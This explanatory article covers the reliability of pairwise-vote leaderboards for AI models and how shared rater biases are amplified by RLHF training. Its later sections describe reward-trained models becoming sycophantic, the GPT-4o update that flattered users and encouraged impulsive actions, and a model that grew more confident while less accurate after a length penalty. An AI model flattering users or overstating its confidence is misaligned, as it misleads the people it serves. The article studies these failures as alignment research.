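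A crowd has one advantage over a single AI judge. Its members disagree, so an analyst can compare people who like a company's style with people who don't. This doesn't help with habits that all the raters share.

### A bias that no fit can find

Suppose every rater gives one model an extra b log-odds for a charming manner that no other model has, and the model has it in every answer. Its log-odds against model j are

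(sᵢ + b) − sⱼ

If all of one model's answers have charm and no other model's do, the regression's column for charm is identical to its column for that model. Lowering the model's strength by 0.3 and raising the effect of charm by 0.3 would then leave every predicted win rate unchanged, and so the likelihood too. More votes would not help separate the two effects.

The fit can adjust for length only because length varies among other models' answers. Even a model that always writes the longest answer can get an adjustment, since the fit estimates the effect of length from votes on the other models. This assumes that extra words affect votes for that model as much as they do for the others. The fit cannot estimate the effect of a manner that only one model has.

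Inattention that all raters share is nearly as hard to detect. If every rater pays attention 70% of the time and otherwise votes at random, even an overwhelming favourite wins only 85% of the votes. In principle, the fit could reveal that ceiling. But when the models are of similar strength, no pair comes near it, so inattention looks the same as smaller differences between the models.

The missing information has to come from outside the votes. Experts with time to check the facts can determine whether the charming model's answers are correct. An editor can rewrite a sample of those answers in a plain style, keeping the content, and new raters can compare each version with a rival's answer. If the win rate falls from 60% for the originals to 52% for the plain versions, the manner accounted for about 57 points of the model's 70-point lead. Someone still has to decide whether a charming manner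 is part of what makes an answer good.

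## Testing whether the scores are reliable

A Bradley-Terry fit will turn almost any set of votes into a ranking, including votes cast at random. Before publishing a ranking, an analyst should check its *reliability* (how similar the scores would be if other raters of the same kind repeated the work) and its *validity* (whether the scores measure what readers think they measure). Many of the checks below come from education research, where teachers compare pupils' essays in pairs and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into marks.

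### Agreement between raters

The simplest check is to have two raters judge the same comparisons and count how often they choose the same answer. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so analysts usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

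Kappa depends on how the analyst labels the votes. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers from models A and B, each picks A's answer 80 times, and they agree on 76 pairs. If the labels are "A" and "B", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is 0.25. If the labels are "first" and "second" and the site randomises the order, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is 0.52. The lower figure leaves out agreement expected from the raters' shared general preference for A. A ranking measures that preference, so the higher figure is more relevant here. With chance agreement at 50%, the 73 to 83% agreement between Chatbot Arena's voters and the Berkeley students is a kappa of 0.46 to 0.66.

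*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares alternative measures of rater agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters but assumes that every item has the same number of judgments. Gwet's AC1 is more stable when raters use one option far more than the others. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. It also allows for missing judgments, so it suits a vendor whose raters judge different but overlapping sets of items. On a public site, hardly any comparison has more than one rater, so the operator has to ask other people to rejudge a sample.

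Low agreement doesn't prove that raters were careless. If 70% of raters firmly prefer A's answers and 30% firmly prefer B's, two raters drawn at random agree only 58% of the time, and kappa is 0.16. Showing raters the same comparison twice would show that their preferences are stable. Careful raters also agree only about half the time when two answers are equally good, so agreement tends to fall as models become closer in quality. James cites critics who consider fixed thresholds for "good" agreement too rigid for subjective tasks.

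A ranking can also be precise when agreement is low, because it averages over many votes. With 1,000 raters like these, each voting once, A's win rate would usually be within 3 percentage points of 70%. The analyst therefore needs to test the scores as well as the individual votes.

### Split-half reliability

To find out whether a different set of raters would produce similar scores, the analyst can split the raters she has:

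1. Divide the raters at random into two halves.
2. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each half's votes.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat with at least 100 random splits and take the median.

She should divide the raters and not the votes. Otherwise, a heavy voter's habits would affect both halves and raise the correlation.

Each half has only half the data, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full ranking. The usual correction is the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.79 into 0.88. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) point out in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that the formula was designed for tests made up of separate questions, not for groups of raters. In their data, though, it brought split-half results closer to separation reliability, the measure described next.

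Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education, and found a median split-half correlation of 0.79, with a range from 0.26 to 0.99. They concluded that it is generally enough to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are items, so that each item appears in about 20. Leaderboards collect far more comparisons per model, but their models can be much closer together than the items in education studies, where the standard deviation of the scores is typically 1.5 to 3.5 log-odds, or about 260 to 610 points on the Elo scale.

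Zhao and colleagues split their painting experts into two halves and compared the halves' rankings. The average correlation was 0.836 when the experts made choices and 0.757 when they gave grades. This supports their finding that choices produce more consistent rankings, but a preference shared by both halves would also raise the correlation.

### Separation reliability

*Separation reliability* needs only one fit. It estimates the share of the variance in scores that is not estimation error:

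(SD² − MSE) / SD²

Separation reliability is (SD² − MSE)/SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the models' scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 60 points and a typical standard error of 20, separation reliability is (3,600 − 400)/3,600 = 0.89.

A leaderboard can have high reliability overall even when the order of its top models is unreliable. If the ten leading models have a standard deviation of only 22 points and the same typical error, their separation reliability is 0.17. Most of the differences between them would be noise, even though the full ranking reliably separates strong models from weak ones. Split-half correlations have the same weakness, so the analyst should calculate both measures separately for the leading models.

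In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) compared scale separation reliability with split-half correlations for 26 groups of raters and found that it estimated them well. The evidence that it also measures correlation with the true scores was mixed. Kinnear and colleagues found a median of 0.91 and one failure, in which nine novice raters produced a separation reliability of 0.76 but a split-half correlation of 0.26. They recommend aiming for at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

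*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) explains that separation reliability can be too high when raters apply different standards, and perhaps also when the true variance of the items is below 1. A variance of 1 equals a standard deviation of 174 leaderboard points, so the warning about low variance may apply to many rankings of AI models. The paper recommends 41 comparisons per item, based on its simulations.

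Differences in taste can also keep reliability low. In three of the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues examined, consumers compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Separation reliability stayed below 0.8 in all three, even with more than 100 comparisons per product. The consumers may have preferred different products, although each made only three to five comparisons.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

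Pairing items of similar strength reduces the number of votes needed, but it can make separation reliability meaningless. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated this kind of pairing as used in school assessments and obtained separation reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

This can happen even if all the essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons, so the fit keeps its score close to theirs. If it had been paired with early losers, it would also have won about half, and the fit would have moved its score back towards theirs. Adaptive pairing makes such corrections rare, so early luck spreads the scores out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays.

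Real assessments show the same pattern. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which two panels separately judged the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. Separation reliability was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Among studies with similar numbers of comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average separation reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Adaptive pairing may not be the cause of this gap, because the studies also differed in their items and judges.

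The software originally paired essays about 0.67 log-odds apart, which gave the favourite a 66% chance of winning. Its developers changed how it chose pairs and recommended a gap of at least 1.5 log-odds, or 261 points, and at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. Kimbell, whose university created the adaptive method, reports that Bramley accepted this solution but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of such concerns.

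Large leaderboards are less vulnerable, because the inflation is worst in the early rounds. A small site that starts choosing close matches after a few votes is much more vulnerable. Splitting its raters into halves afterwards wouldn't fully solve the problem, because votes from both halves would have influenced the pairings. A safer check is to run two panels that choose their pairs independently, as in the essay trial, or to draw some pairs at random and calculate reliability from those alone.

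### Raters and models that don't fit

Reliability figures describe the whole ranking. To find the raters or models responsible for a problem, the analyst can compare each vote with the fit's prediction. If the fit gives the favourite a probability P of winning, and x is 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses, the standardised residual is

z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P))

If a 90% favourite loses, z is −0.9/0.3 = −3, so z² is 9, compared with 0.11 if it wins. *Outfit* is the average of z² over a rater's votes. *Infit* is the sum of (x − P)² over those votes divided by the sum of P(1 − P), which gives less weight to surprises in lopsided pairs. Both should be close to 1 if the rater votes as the fitted model predicts.

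Suppose a rater judges five pairs in which the favourite has a 90% chance of winning and five in which it has a 60% chance. She picks the favourite in three of the 60% pairs.

| Lopsided pairs where she picks the favourite | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Four of five | 1.44 | 1.24 |

A single vote can move outfit from well below 1 to well above it, so outfit means little for a voter who has cast only ten votes. It also barely separates careless raters from careful ones on close pairs. Someone who flips a coin on pairs with a 60% favourite has an expected outfit of 1.08, close to a careful rater's, compared with 4.56 on pairs with a 90% favourite. Values well below 1 can be a warning too, since a rater who always picks the likely winner may be guessing what others prefer.

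The software that Kimbell describes calculated misfit for both judges and portfolios of student work. Judges disagreed about a portfolio with high misfit, and a judge with high misfit judged differently from the group. Either result is a reason to examine the votes but does not by itself justify deleting them, because a careful rater with unusual taste will also have high misfit.

For AI models, it is better to add up the votes on each pair before comparing them with the fit's predictions. In the earlier example, A and C split 100 votes evenly, but the fit predicted 56.7% for A. When outfit is averaged over individual votes, it is within 0.02 of 1 for each model, which gives no sign of a problem. But A's 50 wins against C are 6.7 fewer than predicted, or about 1.3 standard deviations. With 1,000 votes per pair and the same win rates, the shortfall would be more than 4 standard deviations,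 which would almost never happen by chance.

### How many cycles to expect

Chance alone produces many cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparing three equally good models in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so on average a quarter of all sets of three will form one. Ten equal models make 120 sets of three, so about 30 should be cycles.

Cycles become rarer as the models differ more in strength and as votes accumulate. Suppose A is 20 points stronger than B, and B is 20 points stronger than C. The three models form a cycle about 13% of the time with 101 votes per pair, and about 0.1% of the time with 1,001.

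Even a cycle with clear margins can arise by chance when there are many models. The Arena dataset that Daynauth and colleagues studied has 57 models and therefore 29,260 sets of three. If all the models were equal and each pair had 100 votes, about one set would form a cycle in which every winner had at least 60 votes.

Daynauth and colleagues found no significant inconsistency using Kendall's 1940 test. In its usual form, the test compares the number of cycles with the number that coin flips would produce. That standard is easy to meet when a ranking includes both very strong and very weak models. A stricter method is to simulate votes from the fitted strengths, using the actual number of votes for each pair, and count the cycles in each simulation. If the real data contain more cycles than nearly all the simulations, one strength per model is probably not enough to explain the votes.

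### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Because trying every possible set would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method may have missed a smaller set.

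| Data | Votes or games dropped | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two influential votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and GPT-5.1 judged both votes atypical of user preferences. Dropping just three votes changed which models were in the top five.

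This mostly means that the top two models were practically tied. Dropping a vote changes a model's strength by roughly x − P divided by the sum of P(1 − P) over all its votes. For a model with 5,000 votes and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, that sum is 1,000, so removing a loss that had only a 5% chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.17 points. Two such votes can overturn a lead of about a third of a point, which is much smaller than the score's standard error of more than 5 points. Overturning the 7-point lead on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would take several hundred votes, if the top two models had about as many votes as the average model.

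The check is still useful alongside confidence intervals, which account for random variation but not for the removal of the most influential votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found arenas where one model held first place alone, even after accounting for its confidence interval, but lost that position when they dropped a small share of votes. The check also identifies specific votes for an operator to read.

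They suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also had only six models, and they found that rankings are generally more robust when the gaps between scores are larger, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the experts contributed. They also found no general advantage for human judges over AI judges.

Mistakes spread across many votes can also distort a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. An analyst can repeat this on their own data to see how much careless voting it takes to change the ranking.

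### When a reliable ranking is wrong

Reliability checks don't detect a preference that all raters share, and such a preference can even raise measured reliability. Suppose the models' true quality has a standard deviation of 60 points and the typical estimation error is 10 points. Separation reliability is then 0.973, and the scores have a correlation of 0.99 with quality. Suppose raters also share a taste for some style unrelated to quality, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 30 points to the scores. Reliability rises to 0.978 because the added variation isn't estimation error, but the correlation with quality falls to 0.88.

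AI judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested panels of AI models that decide by majority vote. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the majority of a 17-model panel chose the wrong answer 34% of the time, though some of those errors may reflect a single user's unusual taste. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers, the majority was still wrong 23% of the time. Ba and colleagues warn that judges with similar training can agree for the same bad reason, so their agreement may give false confidence. People who share a habit can also make the same mistake.

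Testing validity therefore requires evidence from outside the votes, such as expert judgments. The Berkeley students, for instance, gave GPT-4-Turbo a bigger lead over Llama-2-13B than the voters did. But experts have biases too, as the lawyers' response to longer documents suggests.

Another option is to compare the ranking with tests of ability. The French site's raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Noise limits how high such a correlation can go, but if both measures had a reliability of 0.9, the limit would be about 0.9, so noise alone would not explain why the correlation falls so far short of 1. The rest of the shortfall could come from voters' biases, or from qualities that voters notice and the index doesn't measure, such as clear writing.

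The most direct test is whether people do better work with the models they prefer. Naveed and Fain's experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, because people rated the accuracy-first version lower in discussions, but its feedback on emails was about as useful. A stronger test would have the same people vote on several models and then complete tasks with each one. An operator could also check whether users who prefer a model in anonymous battles later choose it by name, although price and reputation would affect that choice too.

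### What a published ranking should disclose

*Reliability*, a guide from No More Marking, calls separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends reporting it alongside the correlation between independent groups of raters. James also recommends giving confidence intervals for agreement figures and explaining how the study assigned raters. For a ranking of AI models, a reader needs:

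- who the raters were, how the operator recruited and paid them, and how many votes each one cast;
- where the prompts came from, and how the operator chose the pairs;
- the votes for each pair, including ties and rejections, and the rules for removing votes;
- the scores with and without adjustments for style or raters, and how many unreleased variants of each model the developer tested;
- agreement on a rejudged sample, with the formula and labels used;
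- split-half and separation reliability, for all models and for the leading ones;
- the pairs that fit worst, and the smallest known number of votes whose removal changes the leader;
- at least one comparison with expert judgment or task results, including any that disagree with the ranking.

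## What biased comparisons do when they train a model

On a leaderboard, a preference that raters share changes a model's score but not the model itself. When a developer trains a model on the raters' votes, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference changes how the model writes, and even a mild preference can have a strong effect.

### From votes to rewards

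A reward model gives each answer a number, the reward r. *ODIN* (2024), a study of length bias, gives the usual loss for a single vote:

loss = −ln σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here σ is the logistic function, so σ(…) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the vote that the rater cast. Minimising the total loss maximises the likelihood of the votes, as in a leaderboard fit. The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a 90% chance and 2.30 if it gave it a 10% chance, so votes with a low predicted probability change the rewards most.

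A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it relies on features associated with winning in past comparisons. Suppose bold text adds 0.25 to an answer's log-odds of winning. The loss is then lowest when the reward model adds 0.25 to the reward of every answer with bold text. In the next stage of training, that bonus counts as much as a 0.25 increase in reward for getting the facts right.

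### How training amplifies a small bonus

The developer next trains the main model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. The usual aim is to maximise

average reward − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved, and β is the penalty coefficient. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

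old probability × exp(r/β)

When β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.25 multiplies the odds of bold text by exp(2.5), or about 12. The table shows the result for a model that starts with bold text in 20% of its answers, assuming bold and plain answers are otherwise equally good.

| Penalty coefficient β | Odds of bold text multiplied by | Answers with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
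| 0.1 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 148 | 97% |

Training amplifies real quality in the same way, which is why it works. But the bonus lets some worse answers score higher than better ones. If a plain answer is better than a bold one by 0.2 in substance, the bold one still gets 0.05 more reward. If the two answers started out equally likely, training with a β of 0.1 makes the bold one 1.6 times as likely as the plain one.

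These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. They also depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The changes can still be large in practice. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF doubled the average length of the open model Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

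### What random errors do

Random errors mainly weaken the signal. If raters click the wrong answer in a share n of votes, win rates change as they would with an attention rate of 1 − 2n. With 20% of votes flipped, for example, the reward gaps between closely matched answers shrink to about 60% of their true size. The developer can largely make up for this by lowering β, but needs about 1/(1 − 2n)² times as many votes to measure the smaller gaps equally well. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

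Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how noisy votes affect the training of small models that summarised posts or answered questions. They generated votes from a larger model's scores, which they treated as the truth, and then corrupted a chosen share of them. They trained on the resulting data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on the votes without a separate reward model. Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but did harm when the votes were completely random.

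The steep fall at the end fits the arithmetic above. Raising the share of flipped votes from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half.

Later experiments had similar results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a reward model's training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2% with three-quarters random and 53.2% with all random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but as the number of comparisons grew, performance still followed the same trend. The results fit the trend slightly less closely, and the theory behind it predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears.

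Real errors are harder to handle than these simulated ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the signal is weakest there. A reward model can also memorise individual wrong votes and overrate similar answers. The main model then learns to produce those answers because they score well, much as a developer that publishes the best-scoring of ten variants selects partly for luck.

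### When a taste for agreement produces flattery

Raters' liking for answers that agree with the user need not make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if the answer corrects it. At the optimum, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

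Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both over the answers the starting model would give. The average is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether flattery rises or falls.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and β is 0.1. If every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than every correction, agreement rises to 54%. If every correction gets 0.1 more, agreement falls to 14%. A model that almost never agrees initially changes little either way, because training has few agreeing answers to make more likely.

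When the penalty is weak, training can increase agreement even if agreeing answers earn less on average than corrections. Suppose corrections all earn 0, while 90% of agreeing answers earn −0.1 and the remaining 10%, which are unusually charming, earn 0.5. Agreeing answers then average −0.04. With the penalty weight β at 1, agreement falls from 30% to 29.6%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 87%, because training strongly favors the few charming answers.

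Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters' choices. When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the penalty is strong, the effect of training on flattery depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction. This average can favor correction even when agreement wins most of the votes. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs and 10% of the time in the rest, agreement wins 50.5% of the votes, but the average log-odds is −0.04, so training would slightly reduce flattery.

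Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others.

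The experiment supports the second half of the argument, from reward to behaviour, but doesn't test the first half, because it did not measure the bias of the raters behind those reward models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on a public site.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product involves feedback other than pairwise comparisons. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

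According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users give these ratings to one answer at a time, so this was not a failure of pairwise voting. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.2 and the thumbs ratings raise it by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.06. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the combined reward by 0.08. At a β of 0.1, the first mix roughly halves the odds of flattery and the second more than doubles them, although neither group's preferences have changed.

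OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The case is stronger evidence that users' approval was a poor check on a model trained partly to win that approval. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users and got good results on their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

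### What the remedies need

Developers can try to correct a bias during training, but most corrections need more than a list of votes.

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Weight raters by reliability | A stable identifier for each rater, many votes per rater, and overlapping work |
| Correct for position | The order in which the rater saw the answers |
| Train separate reward models for groups | Each rater's group, enough votes from each, and a way to match users to groups |
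| Remove length or another known feature | A measure of the feature, and tests on the trained model's own answers |
| Drop or soften doubtful votes | Several votes per comparison, or another estimate of doubt |

Released datasets often lack these records. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes the usual entry as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The entry leaves out who voted and which answer came first. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available but rater identifiers are not reliably available.

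Position bias is the easiest fault to correct if the data records the order in which the responses were shown. The developer adds a position term to the reward difference in the loss, the same term used when fitting a leaderboard, and drops it once the reward model is trained. The correction matters less if the order was random.

### Reward models that know who voted

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each rater reports the preference that raters as a whole seem to have, the opposite preference or a tie. The method drops comparisons that come out as ties and gives more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split.

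Huang, Zong and colleagues tested the reliability weights on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The weights raised the ArenaHard win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO from 43.7 to 46.6%. Dropping the votes that raters had marked as least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half as much. With Qwen2.5-7B, the weights lowered the win rate from 78.2 to 77.1%, though they raised it under some other training methods. All these win rates come from an AI judge. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, had no rater identifiers, so they treated votes in the same list position as coming from one rater, which may mix several people together.

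A developer can't easily predict which raters will be reliable without seeing their past votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their inconsistency, which depended on the topic as well as the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also criticises models that assign each rater a single level of reliability across all contexts.

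Rater identifiers help in another way when raters give scores. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used the 0-to-100 scores in PRISM, the survey of raters born in 75 countries. Its method estimates how generous each of 1,394 raters is and how much of the scale each one uses, and pulls both estimates towards the average for raters who have given few scores. This cut the typical error in predicting a rater's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The reward model still picked the right answer in 68.3% of pairs, because shifting or stretching a rater's scale doesn't change which answer the rater scores higher.

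Raj also checked whether demographic groups could replace individual identifiers. Of six traits, including age, region and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to how raters used the scale, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously they rated. This weakens the case for separate reward models by demographic group but doesn't test them directly, because two groups can use the scale identically and still like different answers.

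Separate reward models make the most sense when groups of raters have opposite preferences, because these largely cancel out in a shared reward model, and a model trained with it then suits neither group well. Grouping raters by how they vote might reveal such a split better than grouping them by age, but the developer would still have to work out which group each new user resembles.

### Removing a known bias from the reward

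*ODIN* uses a reward model with two outputs. It trains one to track length, the other to be uncorrelated with length, and their sum to predict the raters' votes. The developer then discards the length output. In the paper's test, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when raters had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected reward model picked it only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. Other methods remove less of the correlation with length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method compared still left a correlation of 0.468 on a different test.

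A cruder method penalizes the model for each token during training. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But the share of open-ended trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change.

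The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, because the model stopped earning reward through length and started earning it through confidence. Removing expressions of doubt shortens an answer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Part of the accuracy may also have been lost because shorter answers leave less room to work something out.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, because training changes which answers the model gives. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the model or select its answers, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed reported enough to rule out such a shift, though that doesn't mean the methods fail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without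 Trade-offs* rescaled rewards to discourage needless length, and Qwen3-8B's answers stayed at 1,178 tokens while its ArenaHard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers earn 0.1 more, the penalty is 0.1. They have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training. Applying it also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

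### Dropping or softening doubtful votes

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most successful method uses six public reward models to judge each pair and drops the vote if most of them disagree with it. A variant reverses those votes instead. The table shows the average reward that Llama 3 8B received from a separate reward model after training on each version of the data.

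| Dataset | No cleaning | Drop the votes | Reverse the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing a vote helps only if the vote was more likely wrong than right. The poor results on three datasets suggest that many of the disputed votes were right, or at least that the raters applied a different standard. The gains from dropping votes may be partly circular, because reward models both selected the votes to drop and scored the outcome.

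Gao and colleagues found that dropping close comparisons helped when raters' errors fell mostly on those, even though the best threshold removed more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were equally likely to be flipped on every pair. They identified the close comparisons from the true rewards, which a real developer can only estimate.

Softening keeps every vote but treats each one as less certain. With *label smoothing*, the developer assumes each vote is, say, 90% likely to be right. Then, even if every rater prefers the same answer, widening the gap between the two answers' rewards beyond ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, no longer lowers the loss. This limits how much one mistaken vote can distort the rewards.

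Another option, which *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies, is to change the loss. In a symmetric loss, the cost of a vote and the cost of its opposite always add up to the same constant C. If ℓ is the cost of the correct vote and a share n of votes are flipped, the expected cost is

(1 − n)ℓ + n(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2n)ℓ + nC

Suppose each comparison's label is flipped with probability n, where n is below one half and the same for every pair. If the loss ℓ is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, the rewards that minimise the expected loss with flips are the same as those that minimise it without them. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, so flips shrink the gaps between the rewards that minimise it.

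None of these methods removes a bias that most raters share, and filtering by agreement may even discard the vote of the one rater who noticed an error.
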